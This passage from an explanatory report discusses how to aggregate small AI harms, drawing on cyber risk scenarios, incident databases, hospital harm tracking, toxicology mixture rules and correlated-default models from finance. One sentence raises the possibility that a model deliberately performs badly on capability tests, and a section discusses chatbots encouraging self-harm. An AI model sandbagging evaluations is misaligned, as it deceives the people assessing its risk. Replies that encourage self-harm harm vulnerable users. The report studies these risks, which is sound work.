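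Their choice of scenarios also matters for small harms. They started with types of attacker, target and attack that can be combined in 560 ways, and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a non-negligible difference. This is another screening threshold, and the nine results do not show how much the discarded combinations would have added.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do add up results within the cyber domain. For each path, they subtract the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with it, then sum the differences, using illustrative values they chose themselves. They do not extend the sum to other domains. Each type of misuse has its own unit of harm, there was too little evidence on biological weapons to give a figure, and for automated AI research they measure the pace of progress instead of harm.

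Even the cyber baseline is very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues take it to be about $500 billion a year worldwide, based on an estimate with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Adding ten new harms of $100 million each would raise that figure by 0.2%, far too little to notice. Such harms would show up only if an assessor calculated the change in harm, or the harm to the hospitals or towns affected.

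Other recent work combines test scores, which is easier than combining harms. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) groups 19 public benchmarks under the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice specifies, and reports that changing the rule for aggregating scores can change both the models' ratings and their order. Suppose one model scores 50 on each of two dangerous skills, while another scores 20 and 70. The first looks more dangerous if the assessor averages the scores, and the second does if the assessor counts only the highest. Both rules are defensible, but counting only the highest score is a poor way to assess accumulated risk because it ignores the other scores.

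*CENTRY* (2026), a model for tracking an AI system's risk over time, defines risk as the expected size of the harm from the system's behaviour. In principle, one such figure could cover every domain, but someone must first specify what counts as harm in each domain and how much of it is acceptable, because the model does not.

None of these numerical models totals harm across domains, and they largely leave out the slower harms. Murray and colleagues say they do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that depend on effects cascading over time, such as labour market disruption. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, also leaves out labour displacement and bias, though it says some of its questions about method may apply to them. It reports no consensus on what the state of the art is, and argues that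 current methods cannot handle the number of variables involved or the interactions between them.

### The scenarios nobody writes down

Kaplan and Garrick anticipated the complaint that a list of scenarios is never complete, and suggested adding a final category for everything else, with its own probability. Modern risk models have an equivalent called a leak term, which is a probability for causes the modeller has not identified. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity, so a route missing from their model contributes nothing to the result. They also say their selection may favour attacks that were common in the past over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving vehicles, but consider this reasonable for a forecast of only the next 12 months.

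Including combinations makes the list much longer. Twenty hazards can form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, and more than a million combinations of two or more. Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can require up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare mix of skills. At a month per model, a single panel would need almost 16 years to model the pairs alone.

Most pairs of hazards will not interact in any important way, so the problem is smaller than this arithmetic suggests. Nuclear engineers use fault trees to find the smallest sets of failures that would cause an accident, but Jackson and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI has no bounded list of failures to start from. An assessor could still avoid much of the work by asking what each hazard depends on. Checking 20 hazards against five shared conditions, such as a common supplier or the same emergency staff, takes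 100 questions instead of 190, one for each pair. The answers also show which groups of three or more hazards could occur together.

People are also poor judges of how likely a story is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in the following year. The average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a complete suspension of relations, and their average was 0.47%. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because every case of it is also a case of the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the whole story easier to believe.

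Tversky and Derek Koehler found a related effect in *Support Theory* (1994), where naming the possibilities made them seem more probable. They asked Stanford students about the probable cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. The students gave natural causes a 58% chance on average. But the estimates for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%) added up to 73%, even though these three categories cover the same deaths.

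Conversely, people underestimate possibilities that a list leaves out. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed several major branches, the estimate for "all other problems" should have risen about sixfold to account for them, but it less than doubled.

These errors pull a combined estimate in opposite directions, so scenario methods don't always understate risk. The total could be too high if it comes from a long list of detailed AI disasters, or too low if it comes from a short list with a token allowance for everything else. Multiplying the steps of a scenario prevents the forecasters' mistake, since the product of several probabilities cannot exceed any one of them. But it doesn't help with missing routes and may make that problem worse. Murray and colleagues note that an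 expert who estimates an attacker's overall chance of success may implicitly allow for methods that a step-by-step model leaves out.

### Combining several routes to survival

In their work on "AI survival stories", the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne instead start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then ask what could prevent it. They describe four ways humanity could survive. Technical limits might stop anyone from building such systems, or society might ban them. If people build them, the systems might have goals compatible with human survival, or safety measures might reliably contain the dangerous ones.

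In this model, humanity perishes only if all four stories fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance of succeeding gets 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Someone who gives each only a 10% chance gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%. An optimist using this model has to say which story they are relying on, though moderate confidence in several stories can add up to considerable confidence in survival overall.

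The calculation works only if each story, once it comes true, removes the danger. In a reply, *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that this holds for decisive risks, such as a sudden attack by a very powerful system, but not for the accumulative kind that Kasirzadeh describes. If ordinary AI systems gradually weaken many connected institutions, a technical limit on more powerful systems does not repair the damage or stop the systems already in use. If technical progress has a 50% chance of stalling, and accumulated harm would still cause a catastrophe in 4% of the cases where it stalls, this omitted route adds 2 percentage points to the optimist's 6%.

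Vredenburgh raises a similar difficulty for the idea that a serious accident would frighten governments into banning dangerous AI. A weakening system may absorb every shock until it reaches a tipping point, so there may be no early accident to react to. Vredenburgh's example is banks before the 2008 financial crisis, which held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the small failures that might have led to stricter rules did not occur.

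The reply identifies a gap in the model but does not estimate its size. The bank example is good evidence that a system can lose resilience without visible failures, but much weaker evidence that accumulated AI harms could threaten humanity's survival, since the financial system recovered after governments intervened. For less extreme outcomes, such as a court system that can no longer keep up with its cases, the objection does not depend on that inference. A model that counts only sudden routes to failure would miss the gradual ones, which are more familiar.

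### What scenario results can add to a total

Scenarios remain useful because people can detect when they are wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from a type of attack by ten and the yearly figures hardly change, its authors have to revise it. One of the nine cyber models predicts a marked rise in ransomware attacks that both lock and steal data once AI systems master a particular benchmark, and security firms should be able to see whether this happens. Murray and colleagues also tested one of their reviewers by secretly falsifying three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasoning behind them, and the reviewer objected to all three. That test covered only one person and one scenario, but it would be hard to run any such test on a general claim that AI is weakening society.

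A chain of steps also shows where to intervene and who could do it. In the ransomware example, the AI developer can restrict help with breaking into networks, the hospital can separate its systems so an intruder cannot spread, and the police can pursue the gangs. Halving the chance of any one step halves the expected damage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using such chains to work out which capabilities would push a risk above an acceptable level and which safeguards would bring it back down. It advises against basing decisions on the risk estimates alone, because the estimates are still unreliable.

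Nuclear regulators use both narrow and broad methods. As Touzet and colleagues explain, a plant's designers must show that it would survive a fixed set of severe accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe combined with the worst single failure of a safety system. The result is a pass or a fail, not a probability. Engineers also carry out broader probabilistic risk assessments. These spread after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where equipment failures and human errors interacted in ways that were hard to predict from the fixed scenarios. AI regulators could likewise use a few demanding scenarios to set a minimum standard and a broader estimate to look for dangerous combinations of failures.

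Scenario results need to share a unit, a time period and a baseline before they can be combined. The nine cyber models largely meet this condition, since all measure yearly damage in dollars against a world with little or no AI. Adding their results still requires a check for overlap. One model follows criminals who steal and sell passwords, and most of the harm occurs when a buyer later uses a password in a ransomware attack. Two other models cover ransomware directly. The researchers suggest linking such models so that the output of one becomes an input to the next, which would also make it easier to avoid counting the same ransom twice.

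Assessors should also record the assumptions behind each scenario, because several scenarios may share an assumption. All nine cyber estimates depend on tests of what AI systems can do. If the tests understate those abilities, perhaps because a model deliberately performs badly, every estimate that relies on them will tend to be too low. Adding more scenarios based on the same tests would not average out the error.

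## Counting and adding small harms

Scenario models estimate harms that have not happened yet. An assessor can also count recorded harms and add them up. However, the public records of AI harm are collections of examples rather than measurements, and the right way to add harms depends on how they vary in size and how they interact.

### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, indexes harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. By mid-November 2026 the incident numbers had reached 1,828. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and more automated list, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which showed about 18,873 entries in early November.

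The OECD total is larger partly because it includes harms that have not happened. Language models sort news stories into incidents, where AI has led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. Recent hazards included a Turkish health office's warning against using AI apps to identify wild mushrooms, and a rumour that a games company might release a title early in case AI made unauthorised copies possible. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that hazards made up 5,312 of the OECD monitor's 14,530 entries at the time of its study.

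Entries also differ enormously in how much harm they describe. The AI Incident Database has one entry for a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to take at least $28 million from more than 20,000 people, and one for a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall and injured nobody.

Conversely, one event can produce several entries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the software gathers articles about an event for four days, and that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. Articles published within the four days can also produce duplicate entries. In September 2026 the monitor had two hazard entries, both dated the 12th, for what seems to be the same call by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development.

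Cleaning the records can greatly change a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. In the AI Incident Database, a language model found 12 matches for the same year and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Almost all of those instances came from two entries that described a general pattern rather than a particular person.

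Many harms never reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters: somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, keep a record and report it, and then the report must be picked up for the database and judged to be within its scope. The chances of passing each filter multiply, so if a robotaxi crash has a 90% chance at each one, about 53% of such crashes will appear in the database, while if a wrongly refused loan has a 50% chance at each, fewer than 2% will. Real pass rates are unknown, but Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic events reported in English to be over-represented and slow, diffuse harms to be missed. The databases are therefore weakest on the harms that matter most when adding up small harms.

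Companies could fill some of these gaps, since they see complaints and faults that never make the news, but they mostly do not. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, gives one reason, which is that a company's written record of harm may become evidence against it in a lawsuit.

### From counts to rates

Reports of AI incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total, according to AI Incident Database figures cited in *TIME* (Booth, 2026). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes the surge as a sign that current ways of preventing harm may be falling short. That may be true, but reports would also surge if AI became safer with each use while people used it far more, or if journalists became more interested.

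Editors' choices also affect how many incidents are recorded. The database added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that many came from working through older reporting, including a deliberate search of Kosovo's local press, and warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision, which allows a direct check on the AI Incident Database. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sources from 2019 to early 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement, and allowing for late news coverage raised it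 only to 0.20. The comparison is a little unfair to the database, which also includes some crashes outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. Even so, the database was almost no guide to which months had the most collisions.

California also records the miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues could calculate incidents per million miles. This rate appeared to fall from late 2020 to late 2024, while the number of incidents stayed roughly flat. The fall was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

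Most AI harms have no equivalent of a mileage record, so researchers have to estimate the number of uses from indirect evidence. For chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues started with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations showing signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to estimates of the total number of American chatbot users, then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the replies were poor.

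| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a poor reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a poor reply | 60% | 33% |

By these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation, but the number of poor replies grew by two-thirds. Assessing total harm requires the number of poor replies, while developers need the rate per conversation to check whether their safeguards work. The estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% probability that use had grown and harm per use had fallen. A poor reply also does not necessarily lead to injury, and the calculation does not estimate how many of the four million did.

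### Tracking small shifts in medicine

Hospitals are better placed than most institutions to measure small harms because they already record what happens to patients. In *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare*, Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker (2026) propose using those records to track harm that accumulates through repeated small changes in diagnosis, training or routine. The term P(harm) is a play on P(doom), slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

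P(harm) is a set of probabilities, each for one clinical task and one version of an AI model. Each is the estimated chance that a patient encounter involving the AI leads to an outcome of at least a chosen severity within a chosen time, adjusted for how ill the patients were. For example, a hospital might estimate the chance that a patient whose scan an AI tool sorted has a seriously late diagnosis within 90 days. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker suggest watching for disagreements between doctors and AI over complex patients, excessive trust in AI advice, lost or never-acquired skills, and bad advice from consumer chatbots. They also include faults in a supplier's model that affect many hospitals at once, though they consider this part less developed.

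Such tracking must be large to detect small increases in harm. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI tool raises seriously late diagnoses from 5 to 5.5 in every 1,000 encounters. A hospital with 100,000 encounters a year would expect 550 cases instead of 500. Chance alone often makes two years' totals differ by 30 or more, so the hospital could easily miss the change. Twenty such hospitals pooling their records would expect 11,000 cases instead of 10,000. That increase is about seven times the typical chance variation, so it could be detected even if no doctor had noticed anything unusual.

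P(harm) is still a proposal. The paper describes the evidence behind it as early and mixed, and treats each type of harm as something to look for, not as an established trend. It also says that the figure does not measure what AI caused unless the hospital has a valid comparison, such as similar patients treated without the tool. The paper declares that Loaiza-Bonilla co-founded two companies and holds AI-related patents.

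### Units, overlaps and benefits

An assessor can add late diagnoses, stolen money and court delays only after expressing them in the same unit. Money is the usual choice, and health economists also use years of healthy life. Converting harms to either unit requires an exchange rate, and the choice of rate can determine the result.

Suppose that in one year AI causes $40 million of fraud, 200,000 hours of extra work for court staff and the loss of 100 years of healthy life. At $50 an hour, the court work costs $10 million. If the assessor values a year of healthy life at $100,000, the health loss is also $10 million, the total is $60 million, and fraud is the largest item. If the assessor uses $500,000 instead, the health loss is $50 million, the total is $100 million, and health is the largest item. People might reasonably defend either value. An assessor can show the effect of such choices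 by publishing the original quantities beside the total. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in recordings, have no accepted conversion to dollars, and leaving them out implicitly values them at zero.

Double counting happens most easily when records come from different sources. If a bank refunds a customer who lost $10,000 to a cloned voice, the customer may report the loss to the police and again in a survey, and the bank may report the refund to its regulator. Adding the three reports gives $30,000. An assessor can avoid this by recording each harm once, for whoever finally bears it (in this case the bank), and treating the reports as evidence about that harm. Harms that cause other harms are harder to count. Extra court filings may take up a judge's time and delay a tenant's case, and the tenant may lose their home because of the delay. A total that includes both the judge's time and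 the lost home is correct only if neither figure already includes the other.

The sum must also allow for harm that AI prevents. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis needs net harm, which is the harm from AI minus the harm from other causes that it displaces. If robotaxis have 50 crashes on journeys where human drivers would have had 80, a list of robotaxi crashes has 50 entries even though switching to robotaxis prevented 30 crashes. Similarly, a count of harms from drafting software in the courts omits the benefit to people who used it to bring valid claims they could not otherwise have brought.

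Whether a benefit cancels a harm depends on the purpose of the estimate. Someone deciding whether a technology is good for society should subtract its harms from its benefits and check that the same people don't bear all the losses. Someone estimating whether the courts will fall behind should count all the hours a judge spends on a tenant's claim, even if the tenant wins, because the benefit to the tenant doesn't give the court any time back. Software that helped clerks process filings faster would count as an offset because it reduces the load on the same courts.

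### Sums of independent harms

Once the harms share a unit and a time period, the calculation is simplest if they are independent. The formula for two independent routes of attack extends to any number of harms. If n harms each have probability p of occurring in a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 harms at 0.1% each, that is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. At least one harm would therefore occur in most years, even though an assessor looking at any single harm would expect it only about once in a thousand years.

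Under the same assumption, many harms rarely occur in the same year. These 1,000 harms average one a year in total, and five or more would occur in only about one year in 270. If the harms share a cause, this calculation will usually understate how many occur in the worst years, even if the average is right.

Harms that happen all the time need a different calculation, because the uncertainty is about their total cost. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 independent AI-related errors a year, which cost $1,000 each on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of $1,000. The expected total is $10 million. The standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of errors, because errors that cost more than usual tend to offset those that cost less. Here it is $100,000, or 1% of the expected total, so a year that cost even 5% more than expected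 would be extremely unlikely.

Many small harms with thin tails, meaning that very large ones are extremely improbable, add up to a large but predictable total. An insurer can set a premium for a predictable total, but the total may still be more than an organization can afford. If the office has $9 million for corrections, it will run out almost every year, even with no unusual event and no single error worth investigating.

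### When the largest event dominates

Some harms vary much more in size. Among recent entries in the two databases, reported losses to AI-enabled scams range from about $2,000 to $129 million. The smallest loss was that of a man in Indore, who was tricked by an AI-generated copy of a relative's voice, and the largest involved the impersonation of company executives. If a harm has a heavy tail, the balancing that made the benefits office predictable works badly, because small cases can't offset an enormous one, however many there are.

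The difference is clearest with two losses. In the thin-tailed case below, the chance that a loss exceeds a given size halves with every $10 million added to that size. In the heavy-tailed case, the chance that a loss exceeds x million dollars is 1/x, so a loss ten times as large is only ten times less likely.

| | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one loss exceeds $200 million | About 1 in a million | 1 in 200 |
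| Chance that two independent losses together exceed $200 million | About 1 in 70,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| Share of those cases in which one loss exceeds $200 million by itself | 13% | 97% |

With thin tails, the total usually reaches $200 million because both losses are large, but with heavy tails it is nearly always because one loss is very large and the other adds little. Mathematicians have proved a general version of this for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions called subexponential. For a fixed number of independent losses from the same such distribution, the ratio of the chance that the sum exceeds x to the chance that the largest loss exceeds x approaches 1 as x grows. They sometimes call this the principle of a single big jump.

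The strongest mathematical case for concentrating on big scenarios is that, if AI harms are independent and heavy-tailed, a catastrophic total will almost always include one catastrophic event. An assessor who understands such events therefore understands most of the danger. A thousand smaller harms would barely affect total harm in the worst year, although they would change the average.

However, the result has conditions, and small AI harms may violate several of them. It applies only to totals far above the usual one, and it assumes a fixed number of harms. If 500,000 people a year each lost $2,000 to cloned voices, they would lose $1 billion in total, nearly eight times as much as the executive scam. A system that fails when losses reach $900 million would then fail in an ordinary year. The number of harms is not fixed either, since cheap software lets criminals attempt more scams.

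Many harms have a ceiling. A scammer cannot take more than the victim can raise, and a single court filing can use up only so much of a judge's time. When every harm has a low ceiling, an extreme total has to come from many harms together. Shared causes can also produce an extreme total without any single extreme harm, because they can set off a thousand moderate ones in the same week.

The result also doesn't hold if harms do more damage together than they would separately. It depends on the assumption that two losses of $10 million do as much damage as one of $20 million. That assumption fails for a hospital that can cope with either of two shortages but not with both.

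Incident databases cannot show which AI harms have heavy tails. Journalists favour large losses, so news reports make large losses seem more common than they are. A few articles about a general problem can also look like giant events, as two of the twelve self-harm entries did. Applying the result to a particular harm requires a record that also includes the small cases, such as a bank's complete list of fraud claims.

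### How toxicologists add small doses

Toxicologists have the most developed methods for adding exposures that seem harmless one at a time. They adjust each dose for the chemical's potency, add the adjusted doses, and then work out the effect of the total, rather than adding the visible effects of each dose.

This method, concentration addition, treats chemicals that act in the same way as if they were stronger or weaker dilutions of one another. If cᵢ is the dose of chemical i in a mixture, and ECᵢ is the dose that would produce a given effect alone, the mixture produces that effect when c₁/EC₁ + c₂/EC₂ + ... = 1. For example, half the effective dose of one chemical plus half the effective dose of another has the same effect as the full dose of either. The World Health Organization uses the same idea for dioxins. According to *Environmental Pollutants and Metabolic Disorders*, its toxic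 equivalency factors express the potency of each dioxin-like chemical relative to the most potent one, the dioxin released in the industrial explosion at Seveso in Italy.

For chemicals that act on different targets in the body, toxicologists use a model called independent action instead. If E₁, E₂ and so on are the effects of each chemical alone, as fractions of the maximum effect, the combined effect is 1 − (1 − E₁)(1 − E₂)... This is the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs, with effects in place of probabilities.

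The two methods can disagree sharply at low doses. Suppose eight chemicals share a response curve in which a dose d produces an effect of d²/(1 + d²), where d = 1 is the dose that gives half the maximum effect. Each chemical is present at d = 0.1, which alone gives an effect of 1%. Independent action predicts a combined effect of just under 8%, about the same as adding the eight effects. Concentration addition adds the doses to get 0.8, which gives an effect of 39% on the curve. Eight times the dose produces about 39 times the effect because the curve is almost flat at very low doses and then steepens.

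Elisabete Silva, Nissanka Rajapakse and Andreas Kortenkamp ran an experiment of this kind in *Something from "Nothing"* (2002). They chose eight chemicals that weakly mimic the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, used in plastics, and genistein, found in soya. They measured each one's effect on yeast cells engineered to respond to oestrogen, then mixed the eight in proportion to their potency so that none would dominate. In the crucial tests, each chemical's concentration was below both the highest level that had shown no effect by itself and the level that would produce 1% of the maximum response.

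If the separate effects had simply added up, the mixture would have produced less than 8% of the maximum response. The actual response was substantial. Concentration addition predicted it very well, while independent action and simple addition of effects both clearly underestimated it. Results in yeast may not hold in animals, but *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture* describes a similar test in fish, in which oestrogenic chemicals had a joint effect of more than 50% at concentrations that had no detectable effect individually.

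Later work supports the method but does not show that it always works. Evans, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2012), in *Additive Mixture Effects of Estrogenic Chemicals in Human Cell-Based Assays*, tested mixtures of up to 17 chemicals in human cells. They describe a growing body of experiments in which concentration addition predicts the result well, along with some that show small deviations. "No observed effect" means only that the test could not detect one, and the experiments show that treating undetected effects as zero can lead to underestimating the effect of a mixture.

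### The hazard index and Europe's mixture factor

Regulators rarely know the full response curve for every chemical, so they often use a simpler sum called the hazard index. They divide a person's exposure to each chemical by the level considered safe for it, then add the results. The chemicals and figures below are invented.

| Chemical | Exposure (mg per kg of body weight a day) | Safe level | Exposure ÷ safe level |
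|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| **Hazard index** | | | **1.15** |

Each exposure is well within its limit, but the index is above 1, so the regulator has reason to look more closely. An index above 1 does not mean anyone will fall ill, because safe levels usually include a wide margin. The sum makes most sense if all four chemicals affect the same organ in a similar way.

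Calculating a hazard index requires knowing which chemicals occur together. European law, under the REACH regulation, mostly assesses chemicals one at a time, and a manufacturer seldom knows what else its customers will encounter. Many scientists therefore want a mixture assessment factor, which would divide every chemical's limit by a fixed number to leave room for the others. SCI's *Chemicals regulation* (2025) compares the total that people or ecosystems can tolerate to a cup, of which each chemical may fill only a fraction. With a factor of five, each chemical in the table could use at most 0.20 of its safe level. A, B and C would have to come down but D would not, and the index would fall to 0.80. Supporters see it as an advantage that the factor affects only the chemicals that contribute most.

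In June 2025, Rudén wrote to the European Commission on behalf of 250 scientists, asking it to include the mixture assessment factor in a planned revision of REACH (*European Researchers Urge Introduction of the Mixture Assessment Factor*, 2025). According to *Too little, too late* by the EEB, a federation of environmental groups, the Commission considered limiting the factor to chemicals sold in high volumes, as the chemical industry's trade body demanded.

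The revision has since stalled. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a draft in September 2025, and that in April 2026 the responsible commissioner announced there would be no proposal, saying companies needed legal certainty. The industry association pinfa took this to suggest that the mixture factor had been abandoned or postponed for now. Scientific work has continued separately, and in February 2026 the Commission published a notice of a new mandate on mixtures for its scientific committee on health and environmental risks. The dispute is now more about who should bear the cost of allowing for combined effects than about whether small doses can add up.

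### From chemicals to AI harms

The chemical evidence strengthens the case against treating small AI harms as zero. If damage rises slowly at first and then steeply, as it did in the yeast, small harms together may do far more damage than their separate effects suggest.

The analogy is weaker for calculating the combined harm. Oestrogen-like chemicals act on the same receptor, so a laboratory can measure how much of one equals a given amount of another. There is no such measure for a forged recording, a late diagnosis and a stolen password. Converting them into dollars does not solve this, because two harms that cost the same may strain different institutions. A common unit is easier to find within a single institution. For a court, it could be hours of judges' time.

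Toxicologists can test their predictions by giving the same mixture to a thousand identical dishes of cells. Nobody can expose identical societies to different combinations of AI harms, and people respond to harm in ways that cells do not. After a wave of voice-cloning fraud, for example, banks change their checks and criminals then change their methods, so the harm from a given number of cloned-voice calls shifts from year to year.

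Borrowing a mixture factor would not require a regulator to know exactly which harms will coincide, but it would require an estimate of how many AI developers will come close to their limits. Suppose the regulator set each developer's limit at a fifth of the harm that society is prepared to tolerate. The total would stay within bounds only if no more than about five developers came close to their limits, and ten developers at the limit would produce twice the tolerable harm. Chemical regulators can use measurements in blood or rivers to estimate how many substances contribute most of the risk. An AI regulator would have to guess the number of developers, and revise the guess whenever new ones entered the market.

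## Common causes that make small harms coincide

Many AI harms are unlikely to be independent, because they can have a common cause, a single condition that makes several harms more likely at the same time. A recession, for example, would bring more people to court without a lawyer and leave the courts with less money to deal with them. A shared model or supplier can also be a common cause. A fault in one popular chatbot could appear in thousands of legal documents in the same week.

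### The one-factor model

Banks have the same problem with loans, because borrowers who rarely default in normal times may default together in a recession. To estimate how many will do so, banks often use a one-factor model that Oldrich Vasicek developed for loan portfolios. The model can also describe AI stressors.

Each stressor gets a score for the year and occurs if its score is low enough. Part of the score is the stressor's own luck, Zᵢ, which is different for each one. The rest comes from a shared condition, M, which is the same for all of them and might represent the economy or the reliability of a widely used model. Both are random draws from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is

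Xᵢ = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ

The latent correlation, ρ, sets how strongly the shared condition affects the stressors. At 0, each stressor's score depends only on its own luck, and at 1, all the stressors get the same score. It is called "latent" because it is the correlation between the hidden scores, not between the events themselves.

For a stressor to have a 1% chance of occurring each year, the cut-off must be −2.33, because a normal draw falls below that value 1% of the time. For any given value of M, the stressors are independent again, each with probability

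p(M) = Φ((−2.33 − √ρ · M) / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normal draw falls below z. If ρ is 0.2, each stressor has a chance of about 0.5% in a middling year, when M is 0. In a bad year, when M is −2, the chance is about 5.5%. With 1,000 stressors, that is the difference between about 5 occurring and about 55.

When there are this many stressors, their individual luck largely averages out, and the share that occurs depends almost entirely on M. This gives the large-portfolio formula for the chance that more than a share x of them occur, where p is the yearly chance of each one and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ:

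P(share > x) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) · Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ)

A threshold of 50 out of 1,000 corresponds to x = 5%. When p is 1% and ρ is 0.2, the expression in the outer brackets is −1.91, so the chance of exceeding the threshold is about 2.8%. The table compares this chance with those for other values of ρ.

| Latent correlation | Expected number a year | Number in a median year | Chance of at least one | Chance of more than 50 |
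|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 99.996% | Below 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0.1 | 10 | About 7 | 96% | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 10 | About 5 | 85% | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | 10 | About 3 | 73% | 4.1% |

The expected number of stressors is 10 in every row, so an assessor who only adds up expected harms will get the same answer whatever the dependence. But the chance of more than 50 stressors in a year rises from practically zero to about 1 in 36 when ρ is 0.2.

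Dependence also makes it less likely that at least one stressor occurs in a given year, because it concentrates the same average number in fewer years. If ρ is 1, no stressors occur in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 occur in the other one. Dependence therefore makes a system safer if any single stressor would break it, but more dangerous if it can cope with 20 stressors but not 50, as a court system might. It also makes the typical year calmer, so a few good years are poor evidence that the risk is low.

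Dependence of this size is very hard to see in records of individual harms. When ρ is 0.2, the chance that two particular stressors both occur in a year rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,000, and the correlation between the events themselves is only about 0.02. Thirty years of records would almost certainly contain no year in which both occurred, whether or not the two were linked, so an assessor will usually learn more by finding out what the stressors depend on.

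The model assumes that one shared condition affects every stressor equally, but some real harms partly replace each other, as when criminals give up one type of scam for another. The model may also understate how often extreme harms coincide, because it uses a normal distribution and the shared condition could have a heavier tail. Nobody has measured ρ for AI harms in general, so the value of 0.2 is only an illustration. An assessor who knows nothing about dependence can still put bounds on the total.

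### Mortgage securities before 2008

The best-known example of misjudged dependence comes from finance. In the years before the 2008 crisis, banks pooled mortgages and other risky loans and sold claims on the pools, and rating agencies judged many of these claims to be almost free of risk. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) explain in *The Economics of Structured Finance* how much those ratings relied on assumptions about how likely the loans were to default together.

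A simple example is a pool of two bonds, each with a 10% chance of defaulting. A bank sells two claims on the pool. The junior claim takes the first loss and fails if either bond defaults, while the senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 1% chance of failing. If they are perfectly correlated, it has a 10% chance, so pooling has not made it any safer than the bonds themselves. With three independent bonds, the safest claim has a 0.1% chance of failing, because all three would have to default.

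Even if an analyst estimates each bond's risk perfectly, weak dependence between defaults can make that last figure much too low. Suppose there is a housing slump one year in ten, in which each bond has a 30% chance of defaulting, and in other years the chance is about 7.8%. Each bond's average chance is still 10%, and the correlation between any two defaults is only 0.05, but the chance that all three default, and so the safest claim fails, triples to 0.3%. If the chance in a slump is instead 50%, and lower in other years to keep the average at 10%, the correlation is 0.2 and the safest claim fails 1.3% of the time, thirteen times as often as under independence.

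Banks made the problem worse by pooling junior claims and dividing them again. In the two-bond example, each junior claim has a 19% chance of failing. A new senior claim on two junior claims from separate pools would fail only 3.6% of the time if all the bonds defaulted independently. Each round multiplies small probabilities, so the result depends more on the assumption of independence. Coval and colleagues point out that after several rounds, errors too small to affect the rating of an ordinary bond could completely change the rating of the final security.

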